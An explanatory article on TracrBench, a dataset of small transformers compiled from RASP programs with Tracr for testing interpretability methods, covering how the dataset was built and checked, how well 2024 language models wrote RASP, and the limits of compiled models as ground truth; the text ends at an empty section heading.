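# TracrBench: a dataset of transformers compiled from known programs for testing interpretability methods

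## What problem do transformers compiled from programs solve?

TracrBench is a collection of 121 small neural networks for testing interpretability methods, which researchers use to try to find out how a network arrives at its output. Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer (2024) presented it at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Each network is a transformer, the design behind current language models, and runs a short program that a person can read. A compiler called Tracr wrote the networks' weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes, directly from these programs, without any training. Researchers can therefore check what an interpretability method finds in a network against the program it runs.

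### The missing ground truth

Engineers choose an ordinary network's design and training procedure, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody writes down the resulting algorithm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out from the weights and the activations (the intermediate values that the network computes on a given input). They may conclude that one component counts and another moves numbers around, but that account can be detailed, plausible and wrong. Checking it requires the ground truth, meaning the correct account of how the model works, which isn't available for an ordinary network.

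A model's behaviour is a poor guide to its mechanism, because different algorithms can compute the same function. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) gives a small example built with Tracr, in which two programs detect the letter pair "ab". One uses a joint rule for the pair; the other checks separately whether the previous letter is an a and whether the current one is a b, then combines the results. The programs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 strings of a's and b's up to length four. Trained networks vary in the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time) that track whether a string of bits so far holds an odd or even number of ones. All 30 are 100% accurate, but the smallest group of internal units that reliably carried the answer had two units in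 ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Researchers can test an explanation of a network by changing its activations and observing the output, but several explanations can pass even these stricter tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applied strict causal criteria to small trained networks and found many different sets of components that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations for any one set. Some quality scores also fail to distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits activations into separate features, to transformers with random weights, and the automated scores rated the features as interpretable. The paper argues that a good score is not evidence that the tool finds more in trained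 models, but leaves open whether it does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists further cases of methods that yield explanations for random networks.

A random network can serve as a negative control, since a sound method should find no algorithm there, but it can't serve as a positive control, a network in which the method should find one particular thing. The field still needs positive controls. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has "no precise notion of a valid interpretation", and the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still counts evaluation and benchmarking among the open problems.

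*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) discusses two ways to get partial ground truth that predate compilers. The first is to reuse mechanisms that researchers have already reverse-engineered in trained models. Finding these mechanisms takes a lot of labour, and the resulting account may be incomplete. For example, researchers later had to amend a well-known hypothesis about "induction heads" even for very small transformers. The second is to alter the training data, for instance by planting a correlation between an image's background and its label, so that the network has a known cue to rely on. This determines only part of how the model works, and researchers had done it only for image classifiers.

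### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and numbers in most of the examples below. The model keeps a vector for each position in the sequence, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back to it. This vector is called the residual stream, and it carries information from earlier layers to later ones.

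A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, and the number of layers is fixed, however hard the input. An attention head moves information between positions. One matrix, $W_{QK}$, yields a score for every pair of positions, and the softmax function turns the scores for each receiving position into weights that sum to one. A second matrix, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies from the positions with high weight and where in the residual stream it writes the copy. An MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

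### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) turned these parts into a programming language, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP). Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence as long as the input. The only other objects are selectors, which are square tables of true and false values with one row and one column per position. Tracr's version of RASP has two built-in sequences and five main operations, shown here on the input [3, 1, 2].

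| Name | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| tokens | the input | [3, 1, 2] |
| indices | the positions, counted from 0 | [0, 1, 2] |
| Map | a function applied to each entry of one sequence | Map(x + 1, tokens) = [4, 2, 3] |
| SequenceMap | a function applied to two sequences, entry by entry | SequenceMap(x + y, tokens, indices) = [3, 2, 4] |
| Select | a selector that compares every entry of one sequence with every entry of another | Select(tokens, tokens, <) has the row [false, true, true] for the entry 3, since 1 and 2 are smaller |
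| SelectorWidth | the number of trues in each row of a selector | for that selector, [2, 0, 1] |
| Aggregate | for each row, the average of the entries that the selector marks | for that selector and tokens, [1.5, none, 1] |

When a selector row marks a single entry, the average is that entry, so Aggregate can also move values between positions. Map and SequenceMap work on each position separately, so a program can get information about the rest of the sequence only through a selector.

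Sorting shows what this does to a programmer's habits. For a list without repeated numbers the whole program is four lines:

```
smaller    = Select(tokens, tokens, <)
target_pos = SelectorWidth(smaller)
sel_new    = Select(target_pos, indices, ==)
sorted     = Aggregate(sel_new, tokens)
```

For the same input, [3, 1, 2], the first line marks which entries are smaller than each entry. The second line counts them, giving [2, 0, 1], because the 3 has two smaller entries, the 1 has none, and the 2 has one. Each count is the entry's position in sorted order, starting from 0. The third line therefore matches position 0 with the 1, position 1 with the 2, and position 2 with the 3. The fourth line moves the entries to those positions, and the output is [1, 2, 3].

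To sort a list, a Python programmer would more likely step through it and swap neighbours until nothing was out of order. RASP can't express this method, because the number of swaps depends on the input and RASP has no input-dependent loops or branches. This restriction matches the transformer, which has a fixed stack of layers and cannot repeat one until some condition holds. (*ALTA*, a later language in the same line, allows loops and can compile to a transformer variant that reuses its layers.) A RASP program must process every position at once, in a number of steps set in advance. Comparing every entry with every other is inefficient on an ordinary computer, as Thurnherr and Scheurer note, but it is the straightforward solution in RASP.

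Counting smaller entries gives repeated numbers the same position. In [2, 1, 2], both 2s have one smaller entry, so both go to position 1 and position 2 stays empty. Adding a small fraction of its index to each entry before comparing fixes this. The list becomes something like [2.0, 1.1, 2.2], and the counts become [1, 0, 2].

A transformer trained to sort may learn a different algorithm from the one a researcher expects. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer, the size their RASP sorting program required. When they removed a layer and trained again, accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.0%. The one-layer models had nearly uniform attention patterns, and they appear to have exploited the small set of possible tokens by counting how often each occurred and working out the sorted order from the counts. A researcher who assumed that these models used the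 RASP solution would have misinterpreted them, and could not have detected the mistake from their accuracy.

### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues used RASP to predict how many layers and heads a task needs, but they did not produce actual weights. Lindner and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built Tracr, which produces the weights in six stages.

1. Tracr traces the program into a graph, with a node for each operation and links for what depends on what.
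2. It works out which values each node can take. The vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed, so the list is finite; target_pos, for example, can only be a whole number no larger than the maximum length.
3. It translates each node separately. Map and SequenceMap become MLPs, which act as lookup tables when the values are discrete. A Select and its Aggregate together become one attention head, with the Select in $W_{QK}$ and the Aggregate in $W_{OV}$.
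4. It assigns the pieces to layers, so that everything a piece depends on comes earlier.
5. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others and reserved for that variable throughout the network.
6. It merges pieces that share a layer and writes out the final weight matrices.

By default, a variable gets one direction for each value it can take, with a 1 in the direction of the current value and 0 in the rest. A quantity that an attention head averages gets a single direction, and the magnitude along that direction is the quantity's value. One of the paper's example programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiled transformer's residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input embeddings, one marks whether the current token is an x, and one holds the fraction.

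A row of a selector may contain no true entries, but softmax weights always sum to one, so an attention head can't represent such a row exactly. Tracr therefore adds an extra token at the start of every sequence. It gives true entries a score of 1, false entries 0 and the start token ½, then multiplies all the scores by 100 before the softmax. The start token then receives almost all the weight when the row has no true entries and almost none otherwise.

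SelectorWidth also uses the start token, in this case to count marked entries, and needs a head and an MLP. The start token scores as high as a marked entry, so with *w* marked entries the head spreads its weight evenly over *w* + 1 tokens. The head copies a value of 1 from the start token and 0 from the others, which leaves 1/(1 + *w*) in the residual stream. The MLP then recovers *w* from this value. For the 3 in [3, 1, 2], the head outputs 1/3 and the MLP turns it into 2. For the 1, the head outputs 1 and the MLP turns it into 0.

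The sorting program compiles to two attention layers and two MLP layers. The first attention layer and the first MLP compute target_pos. The second attention layer moves each number to its place. The second MLP does nothing, and is there only because Tracr pairs every attention layer with an MLP.

By a known mapping from weights to function, Thurnherr and Scheurer mean that we can name the operation each block of weights carries out and the variable each direction in the residual stream holds. If a method attributes part of the sorting to the second MLP, anyone can see that it is wrong. However, given what *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found in trained networks, some other description of the weights might pass the same causal tests as the program Tracr compiled. A benchmark of this kind would count that description as wrong.

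### What compiled models were for, and why there were few

Lindner and colleagues listed several uses for compiled models, starting with test cases for interpretability tools and eventually whole benchmarks. They also suggested replacing parts of a trained model with compiled parts, to check whether researchers understand the originals, and using compiled models to build intuition about what transformers can do. In their own experiments, they studied superposition, in which a network packs more features into its residual stream than the stream has dimensions. They compressed compiled models into fewer dimensions by training a single projection matrix and freezing everything else. The letter-counting model went from 14 dimensions to 6 without loss. The sorting model stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original's, where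 1 would be a match. It had apparently begun to store the target position as a single number instead of using a separate direction for each value, so the original labels no longer described it exactly.

Writing a program for Tracr takes more work than compiling it, and in 2023 it required a person who had learned to think in selectors. Tracr also supports only part of the RASP language. For example, it does not accept selectors joined by "and" or "or", so its sorting program handles repeated values by adding fractions, where Weiss and colleagues had used a compound selector. Thurnherr and Scheurer blame the labour of writing programs and the steep learning curve for Tracr's limited adoption. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tracr*, one of the developers wrote that the team would not prioritise further work on the compiler until it saw researchers using it in practice.

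By 2024, two projects had generated RASP programs in bulk by randomly recombining a few elementary operations, to train models that translate weights back into code. Thurnherr, who worked on one of the projects, and Scheurer judged these programs often hard to decipher and unlike any realistic algorithm. For a test set, they wanted programs that do something recognisable, such as sorting a list or checking for a palindrome, and they used language models to write them.

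## How was TracrBench built and checked, and what does it contain?

### Where the programs came from

Thurnherr and Scheurer chose the tasks before anyone wrote code for them. They asked language models for simple algorithms that turn one sequence into another, and picked the suitable ones by hand. They took some others from a 2024 paper by Eric Michaud and colleagues on recovering programs from trained networks. The final list has 121 tasks, which range from incrementing every entry to swapping the largest entry with the smallest.

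They then gave each task description to gpt-4-0125-preview, the strongest model available to them at the time, and asked for a RASP program. Of the 121 programs it wrote, 49 were correct. Thurnherr, who did the practical work of the project, wrote the other 72 by hand, about 60% of the dataset. The published list of tasks doesn't mark which programs were handwritten. The paper's subtitle, *Generating Interpretability Testbeds with Large Language Models*, can give the impression that language models wrote the whole dataset, and Sun and Toneva incorrectly describe it as 121 programs generated by GPT-4.

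Of the 121 programs, 20 went into the prompt as worked examples for later experiments, and the other 101 became a test set for language models. (A newer model, gpt-4-turbo, got 57 of those 101 right.)

### The five checks

A program that a language model had written counted as correct only if it passed five checks in a row.

1. The RASP program runs in Python without an error. This catches broken syntax, invented parameters and operations that receive the wrong kind of input, such as a selector in place of a sequence.
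2. Its output matches that of an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs. The authors wrote one such function by hand for every task. This catches programs that run smoothly but do the wrong thing.
3. Tracr's built-in validator accepts the program. Some valid RASP programs compile to a transformer that computes something else, and the validator looks for patterns known to cause this, such as certain averages over several entries.
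4. Tracr compiles the program to weights. This exposes errors such as a division by zero. They can stay hidden until then, because Tracr works out every value that a variable could take, and the 1,000 inputs may not produce all of them.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right output on the same 1,000 inputs. This catches faults that arise in the compilation itself.

The fifth check is useful even after the third because the validator misses some faulty compilations. In *RASP validator fails for some programs*, the GitHub user langosco described a program that computes running totals by multiplying the average of the entries so far by how many there are. For the input [3, 2, 1, 1], the averages are 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.75, and the RASP program correctly outputs [3, 5, 6, 7]. The compiled transformer outputs [3, 4, 3, 4], but the validator did not report an error.

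A second report by the same user, *Invalid compilation caused by categorical Aggregate with default=None*, concerns selector rows that mark no entry. In RASP, Aggregate then returns None, which passes unchanged through later steps. The compiled model apparently turns None into 0 and uses that in later calculations. The Tracr repository has been read-only since April 2025, so any remaining mismatches of this kind will stay.

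Both faults matter for TracrBench. The prompt for the language models includes instructions to use Aggregate for moving single entries and to avoid averaging several, which makes the first fault less likely. It also includes an instruction to leave Aggregate's default value as None, because the programs would otherwise not compile. This means the programs can still have the second fault, and the fifth check is the main protection against it.

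After the automatic checks, Thurnherr and Scheurer reviewed the model's programs by hand. They say they also made sure the 72 hand-written programs were correct, but they don't say whether each one went through all five checks.

### How much the checks can establish

The tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs. Each test input is a list of random length from 1 to 10, the maximum length for which the models were compiled. Even if an entry could take only ten different values, there would be about 11 billion such lists, and 1,000 tests would cover roughly one in 11 million of them. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests.

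The tests could miss errors that affect only rare inputs. For example, one task is to check whether a list is a palindrome. If the entries are drawn at random from ten values and every length is equally likely, the 1,000 test lists most likely include no palindromes with six or more entries (the expected number is about 0.2). A program that wrongly rejected every palindrome of that length would then probably pass. Thurnherr and Scheurer don't explain how they drew the entries, so they may have avoided this problem, and the review by hand may have caught such errors.

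The second check also depends on the hand-written Python function. If that function is wrong, a RASP program with the same mistake will pass, and so will its compiled transformer.

All the comparisons are between outputs, and none of the checks involves inspecting the weights to see whether the transformer computes its output the way the program describes. Users have to rely on how Tracr constructs the weights for that.

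### What the programs do

TracrBench measures a program's difficulty by the number of RASP functions it uses, counting tokens and indices as well as operations. Most programs use 3 to 10 functions, with a peak around 6, but a few use many more, up to 43. The largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million parameters. Even a short program can compile to a large network if its variables can take many values, because each value usually gets its own direction.

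A program's task helps show which parts of a transformer the program needs, while a count of its functions does not. The paper's appendix describes the 101 programs in the test set, which fall into three groups according to what each output entry depends on.

| Each output entry depends on | Programs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| only the value of the same input entry | 42 | make_negation, make_sine, make_clip, make_next_prime |
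| its position, with or without its value | 9 | make_index_parity, make_zero_every_third |
| other entries, or the length of the list | 50 | make_sorting, make_rotate_left, make_check_palindrome |

The last row includes make_check_divisibility, but its description could also mean that the program tests each number separately. In that case, the split is 43, 9 and 49.

Half of the test set, 51 tasks, therefore needs no selector, so MLPs can do the whole computation without attention. Four tasks in the other half, including make_multiply_by_length, use the other entries only to find how many there are. Lindner and colleagues compute the length by making a selector that is true everywhere and counting the true values in one of its rows. Heads that average the contents of several positions are probably rare in the dataset because the prompt includes advice against averaging, although the hand-written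 programs may not follow it.

Several tasks are near-duplicates. make_position and make_set_to_index both replace each entry with its position. make_compute_median and make_set_to_median also appear to be the same task, as do make_histogram and make_count_occurrences. make_apply_threshold and make_replace_small_tokens both set small entries to zero and differ only in the default threshold, which is 3 in one and 2 in the other.

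Programs can also share a mechanism when their tasks have little in common. Thurnherr and Scheurer print the code of make_check_prime, which outputs 1 for each prime number in the list and 0 for every other number. In slightly simplified notation it looks like this:

```
primecheck(n):
    for each i from 2 to int(n/2) - 1:
        if i divides n: return 0
    return 1

make_check_prime = Map(primecheck, tokens)
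```

The paper includes this program to show why lines of code are a poor measure of difficulty. Nearly all of the program is ordinary Python, which a language model can write without understanding RASP, and its only RASP is a single Map applied to the input.

In the compiled transformer, the Map becomes a lookup table with the result of primecheck for each number in the vocabulary. This table is the ground truth for interpretability, so a researcher who searched the network for primecheck's loop of trial divisions would correctly find nothing. The networks for make_sine and make_factorial work the same way and differ mainly in what the table contains.

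Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) encountered this sameness in *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of trained models that derives largely from TracrBench programs. When they used the collection in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, they left out 48 cases because their circuits (the components and connections that carry out the task) duplicated those of eight others.

The printed code also wrongly classes 4 as prime, because for n = 4 the loop has no numbers to try and the function returns 1. It does the same for 0 and 1. If the dataset holds the program in this form, the second check missed the error, either because the reference function makes the same mistake or because these numbers never occurred in the test lists. The compiled transformer may still run its program faithfully, but the label "checks for primes" would be slightly wrong. It is therefore safer to treat a TracrBench model's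 code, rather than its one-line description, as the ground truth.

### Random programs as an alternative

Choosing tasks one by one keeps a dataset small. Two earlier projects used random programs instead. One of them, *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024), generated about 533,000 programs because its decompiler, the network that translates weights back into code, needed far more examples than anyone could write by hand.

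The generator starts with a pool containing only tokens and indices. At each step, it picks one of the five RASP operations at random, favouring those common in hand-written programs, fills in its inputs from the pool, and adds the result to the pool. After a set number of steps, it starts removing variables after using them. The pool shrinks until one variable is left, which becomes the program's output.

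Many of the resulting programs were unusable. Thurnherr and Riesen discarded those that made Tracr crash or failed its validator. They also excluded programs with more than two SequenceMaps, because those could take several minutes to compile instead of less than a second. The programs they kept have 5 to 12 lines. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% had identical code.

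The decompiler is itself a transformer, modelled on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. It receives each weight matrix as one token and writes the program piece by piece. It was tested on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In the first, the decompiler was given the correct beginning of the program before predicting each piece. In the second, it had to continue from its own output.

| Share of outputs that | Continuing the correct code | Continuing its own code |
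|---|---|---|
| match the original program exactly | 30% | 26% |
| compile | 60% | 91% |
| compute the same function as the original | 41% | 73% |

The second column shows the realistic case. The decompiler does better there on the last two measures, perhaps because a program can often be written in several equivalent ways. If the decompiler starts with a different order of steps from the original, it can continue in that order, whereas being given the correct beginning would force it back to the original order.

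These figures may somewhat overstate the decompiler's performance. The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, and since even a sample of 10,000 contained duplicates, some test programs had probably occurred in training. Programs that compute common functions are also easier to match by luck. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that the decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it can decompile, and that it was trained only on compiled weights, which are mostly zeros and look very different from trained ones.

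*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) takes a mathematical approach to the same goal. It proves that, under a simplifying assumption, any GPT-2-type transformer has an equivalent program in a variant of RASP, and that this program can be derived directly from the weights.

A decompiler can be trained on programs that do nothing sensible, because a computer can compare its output with the original code. Many other interpretability methods produce a list of important components or a pattern of attention, and a person has to judge whether these fit the program. This is slow when the programs are random. Thurnherr and Riesen admit that working out what one of their programs does can take a person some minutes, even at 5 to 12 lines. The purpose of a sorting program is obvious, so a wrong account of it is easier to spot.

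That is a good reason to prefer recognisable algorithms, but the choice has a drawback. Many of the simple tasks that people, and apparently language models, produce first are arithmetic on single numbers, which probably explains why half of the test set needs no attention.

### Availability

Tracr produces its models in Haiku, a neural-network library that few interpretability tools use, and Lindner and colleagues expect users to write their own converters. Thurnherr and Scheurer converted the models for TracrBench. They say the dataset contains both the RASP programs and the compiled transformers, and that the transformers are PyTorch models for TransformerLens, a popular library for examining a transformer's internals. Their paper gives no download address or licence.

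*InterpBench* includes 59 models trained to follow the circuits of TracrBench programs. The models are on Hugging Face under a CC-BY licence, and the code is on GitHub under the MIT licence. These licences cover InterpBench's own files and don't determine the terms for TracrBench. Because the 59 models were trained, their weights differ from those of the compiled originals.

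## How well did language models write the programs?

Thurnherr and Scheurer used the 101 test programs to measure how well language models could write RASP. They tested seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with version dates between January and June 2024: gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4-turbo, gpt-4o, claude-3-haiku, claude-3-sonnet, claude-3-opus and claude-3-5-sonnet. The best model solved just over half of the tasks. All seven are now several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence about current models.

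### The test

For each task, the model received a short description, a sample input with its output, and a name for the program. One task was to replace each entry with the parity of its index, so that [5, 5, 5, 5] becomes [0, 1, 0, 1]. The rest of the prompt explained the RASP operations, showed how to use them, and included the Tracr source code that defines them. It also listed rules, including RASP's ban on loops and branches that depend on the input.

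The prompt asked the model to restate the task with a new example, write a plan, and check the plan against the source code before writing the program.

Thurnherr and Scheurer used three versions of the prompt, with zero, one or 20 finished RASP programs as examples. To save compute, they tried all three only on gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4-turbo, and gave the other models only the 20-example version.

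TracrBench set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0.9 and allowed up to five attempts per task. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed all five checks. Each attempt started from scratch, so the model never saw an error message or the output of a failed program. Requiring only one success in five attempts can hide how unreliable a model is. If a model has a 15% chance of writing a correct program on each independent attempt, it has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

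### The scores

The pass rate is the share of the 101 tasks that a model solved. The difficulty-weighted score counts each program in proportion to the number of RASP functions it uses:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\text{RASP functions in the solved programs}}{\text{RASP functions in all the programs}}$$

Suppose a test has three programs, with 3, 6 and 43 functions, and a model solves only the two short ones. Its pass rate is 2/3, or 0.67, but its score weighted by number of functions is 9/52, or 0.17.

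The paper's text gives figures for four of the models, all with 20 examples in the prompt.

| Model | Pass rate | Difficulty-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-turbo | 0.56 (57 programs) | 0.29 |
| gpt-4o | 0.56 or lower | 0.31 |
| claude-3-opus | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| claude-3-5-sonnet | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The weighted scores are much lower than the pass rates because the models mostly solved short programs. gpt-4-turbo's two scores imply that the 44 programs it failed to write have, on average, about three times as many functions as the 57 it solved. The numbers of programs the two Claude models solved differ by only one, but the programs claude-3-5-sonnet solved were about a fifth longer on average.

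Small differences in the weighted score mean little, because a few long programs account for much of the total weight. If the average program has eight functions, for instance, getting one 43-function program right or wrong changes the score by about 0.05, more than the gap between gpt-4o and gpt-4-turbo.

The pass rate is also a weaker measure of a model's ability to write RASP than it seems. A model that could use only Map and SequenceMap might reach a pass rate of 0.50, because 51 of the tasks need no selector. Thurnherr and Scheurer don't list which tasks each model solved, so it isn't clear how many of gpt-4-turbo's 57 programs needed attention.

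As a baseline, TracrBench tested gpt-4-turbo on the same algorithms in Python, and the model got 96% of them right. It evidently understood almost all of the task descriptions and could find a method for those tasks, so its difficulty was in writing RASP that Tracr could compile. However, the baseline doesn't show that the model knew methods that RASP allows, since RASP programs, unlike Python programs, can't step through a list.

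The RASP programs also faced a stricter test than Python programs do, because they had to compile to a transformer that gave the right outputs. Some of the failures may have been correct RASP programs that Tracr could not compile faithfully. The paper doesn't report how many programs failed each check, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### A broken example in the prompt

To show the format of a good answer, the prompt included a complete sample response for a program called make_max, which replaces every entry with the largest one. In simplified notation, the program is:

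```
count   = SelectorWidth(Select(tokens, tokens, <=))
length  = Map(len, tokens)
is_max  = Select(count, length, ==)
maximum = Aggregate(is_max, tokens)
```

The idea is sound. For [3, 1, 2], the first line counts how many entries are no larger than each entry, which also gives [3, 1, 2]. Only the largest entry has a count equal to the length of the list, so the last two lines can find it and copy it to every position.

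The second line doesn't compute the length, though, because Map applies a function to one entry at a time. Taking the length of the number 3 causes an error in Python, so the program would fail the first of the five checks. A correct version would get the length from a selector that is true everywhere.

The sample response shown to the models also includes the self-check that the prompt asks for, but the check passes the faulty step and lists no changes to the plan. It also misses a second mistake in the plan, where one step describes the count backwards, although the code has it the right way round.

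The prompt has smaller errors too. In one place it calls SelectorWidth "SelectWidth", a function that doesn't exist. In another, it gives the last entry of an output as None and then explains why that entry is 0.

Nobody knows how much these errors affected the scores. A model that copied the faulty line would fail any task that depends on the length of the list, such as make_multiply_by_length. The sample appears to have been in all three versions of the prompt, since the longer two extend the shortest. It probably did less harm in the version with 20 examples, because the prompt mentions make_length among its examples, which would show the correct method. Both models that received all three versions did better with more examples, and part of that gain may have come from examples that corrected the sample's error.

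### Is RASP rare or just difficult?

Thurnherr and Scheurer suggest that the models did worse in RASP than in Python because their training data contained little RASP. RASP's parallel style may also be hard in itself, since a programmer could know every RASP function and still not see how to sort a list without a loop.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because RASP is both rare and parallel, while Python is common and usually written step by step. The results for long programs fit either explanation. If unfamiliarity with RASP caused a mistake in 5% of function calls, a program with 6 functions would be correct 74% of the time and one with 43 functions only 11% of the time. But long programs probably also need more complex reasoning about selectors. Examples in the prompt could also teach both the syntax and the style.

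A better test would ask for the programs in ordinary Python but allow only equivalents of the RASP operations. The model would then have to write parallel algorithms without using an unfamiliar library. If it still failed, the rarity of RASP could not be the main reason.

*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) gives some support to the rarity explanation. The paper covers Form, a language that particle physicists use to process very long algebraic expressions. On a set of 100 tasks, none of the general models tested without documentation produced a valid program. With a syntax guide in the prompt, the best general model gave the right output on 75.5% of 664 fully specified tasks. Chargeishvili then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that had scored zero, on 4,633 examples, after which it got 97.7% of the 664 tasks right without the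 guide.

A lack of examples therefore seems to explain most failures on simple Form tasks. It doesn't explain everything, because the trained model solved only 6 of 41 tasks from a Form tutorial, and no model solved more than 9. The study also shows why TracrBench's second check matters, since GLM-5.3, a general model, wrote programs that ran for 24 of the 44 tutorial tasks, but only 8 gave the right result.

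The evidence from deliberately strange languages is more mixed. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short programming problems in each of five such languages. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and another, Whitespace, uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The prompts included full documentation. The top models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the strange languages, even with up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter.

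Sharma and Chopra think that scarce training data is the main cause, but their figures fit this only partly. They roughly measured how common each language is by counting the GitHub projects tagged with its name, and found 125 for Whitespace and 86 for Befunge-98, whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid. Yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. A language's design evidently matters as well as its rarity. They acknowledge that establishing the cause would require something like an invented language, so that experimenters could control both its complexity and how much the models train on it.

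In the same study, adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Examples may help more with RASP, because Tracr's version is written in Python. Sharma and Chopra cite earlier work on languages derived from Python, where examples raised accuracy in one language from 16.7% to 30.8%.

### What newer models can do

Thurnherr and Scheurer expected models to get better at RASP as their general abilities improved, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the test with newer models. In 2026, Sun and Toneva devised six RASP programs by hand for a study of how to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm.

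The closest evidence comes from coding agents, language models that can edit files, run programs and correct their own mistakes. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents on the same 80 problems in four of the five strange languages. The agents could test their code any number of times and had three chances to submit a solution to each problem. The table compares GPT-5.4's scores with its best results in the earlier study, where it could not run code itself.

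| Language | GPT-5.4 with prompts only | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

The languages were just as rare in both studies, so a lack of training data doesn't necessarily prevent a model from using a language well. But not every agent benefited this much. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, while Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3%.

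In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved Brainfuck problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. This workaround would probably help less with RASP, because Tracr programs are already Python code and the hard part is more likely to be finding a parallel algorithm than keeping track of symbols.

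However, being able to test code should help with RASP. An agent could run the five checks on its own program and fix any failures, which the models of 2024 had no chance to do. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) found that this approach helped with Cangjie, an unfamiliar programming language. An agent that explored and tested the language as it worked did better than models given extra training or relevant documentation.

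A library of helper functions might also help. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems in Brainfuck both with and without written advice drawn from a stronger agent's work. With a small library of helper code, it solved 64. For RASP, such a library could contain functions that compute a list's length or shift its entries. The TracrBench prompt included an instruction to copy out any such function before using it.

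In *The Shape of a Program*, the newest work on generating RASP, Ghanem and Finkbeiner (2026) trained networks to reconstruct programs from their behaviour. The programs were written in a reduced version of RASP, and each was a single operation or a combination of two. The networks were given data on how a program's output changes as one entry of the input varies, and they wrote code to produce the same behaviour. They didn't have to devise an algorithm from a description, as TracrBench requires, so the results are little evidence of how well a general language model would do on TracrBench.

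A current agent would very likely solve more than 57 of the 101 tasks. The task list and a few of the solutions have been public since 2024, so they may be in the training data of newer models. A rerun would need some new tasks to show how much of the improvement came from skill.

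## What can a test on these models show about an interpretability method?

Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend TracrBench for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. The dataset has only 121 small models, and their weights are sparser than those of trained models and differ in matrix rank. A method tuned on them could end up relying on quirks that no trained model has.

TracrBench bases its case for testing on the simplicity of compiled weights. A method that can interpret these weights may still fail on a trained transformer, so passing a test on TracrBench proves little. But a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret the simpler compiled ones, and if so, failing the test is strong evidence against a method. Lindner and colleagues also regard passing tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

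### When a failure might not count

The argument depends on the assumption that interpreting compiled models is an easier version of interpreting trained ones. In some ways it is a different problem, because a method designed for trained models may rely on something that compiled models lack.

Many interpretability methods use gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an activation. Tracr scales up attention scores, so a head that should attend to one entry gives it a score of 100 and the start token a score of 50. The start token then gets about $e^{-50}$, or 2 × 10⁻²², of the attention. The derivative of an entry's attention weight $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is also practically zero here. A tiny change in the head's input therefore has no measurable effect on where the head attends, although a different token could redirect it completely.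 A gradient-based method might wrongly rate this input as unimportant, yet work well on a trained model with softer attention.

Tracr models can't test whether sparse autoencoders separate overlapping features, because Tracr gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. *InterpBench* has more realistic models, but it still omits sparse autoencoders from its comparison because each model has too few features for a meaningful result.

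A failure on these models is stronger evidence against methods that only intervene on a model and observe its output than against other methods. ACDC (Automated Circuit DisCovery), for example, works backwards from the output and drops each connection whose disruption barely changes the result. It needs neither gradients nor overlapping features, so a failure on the sorting program would be hard to attribute to the model's unusual weights. For other methods, a researcher would first have to rule out that the weights caused the failure.

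### How compiled weights compare with trained ones

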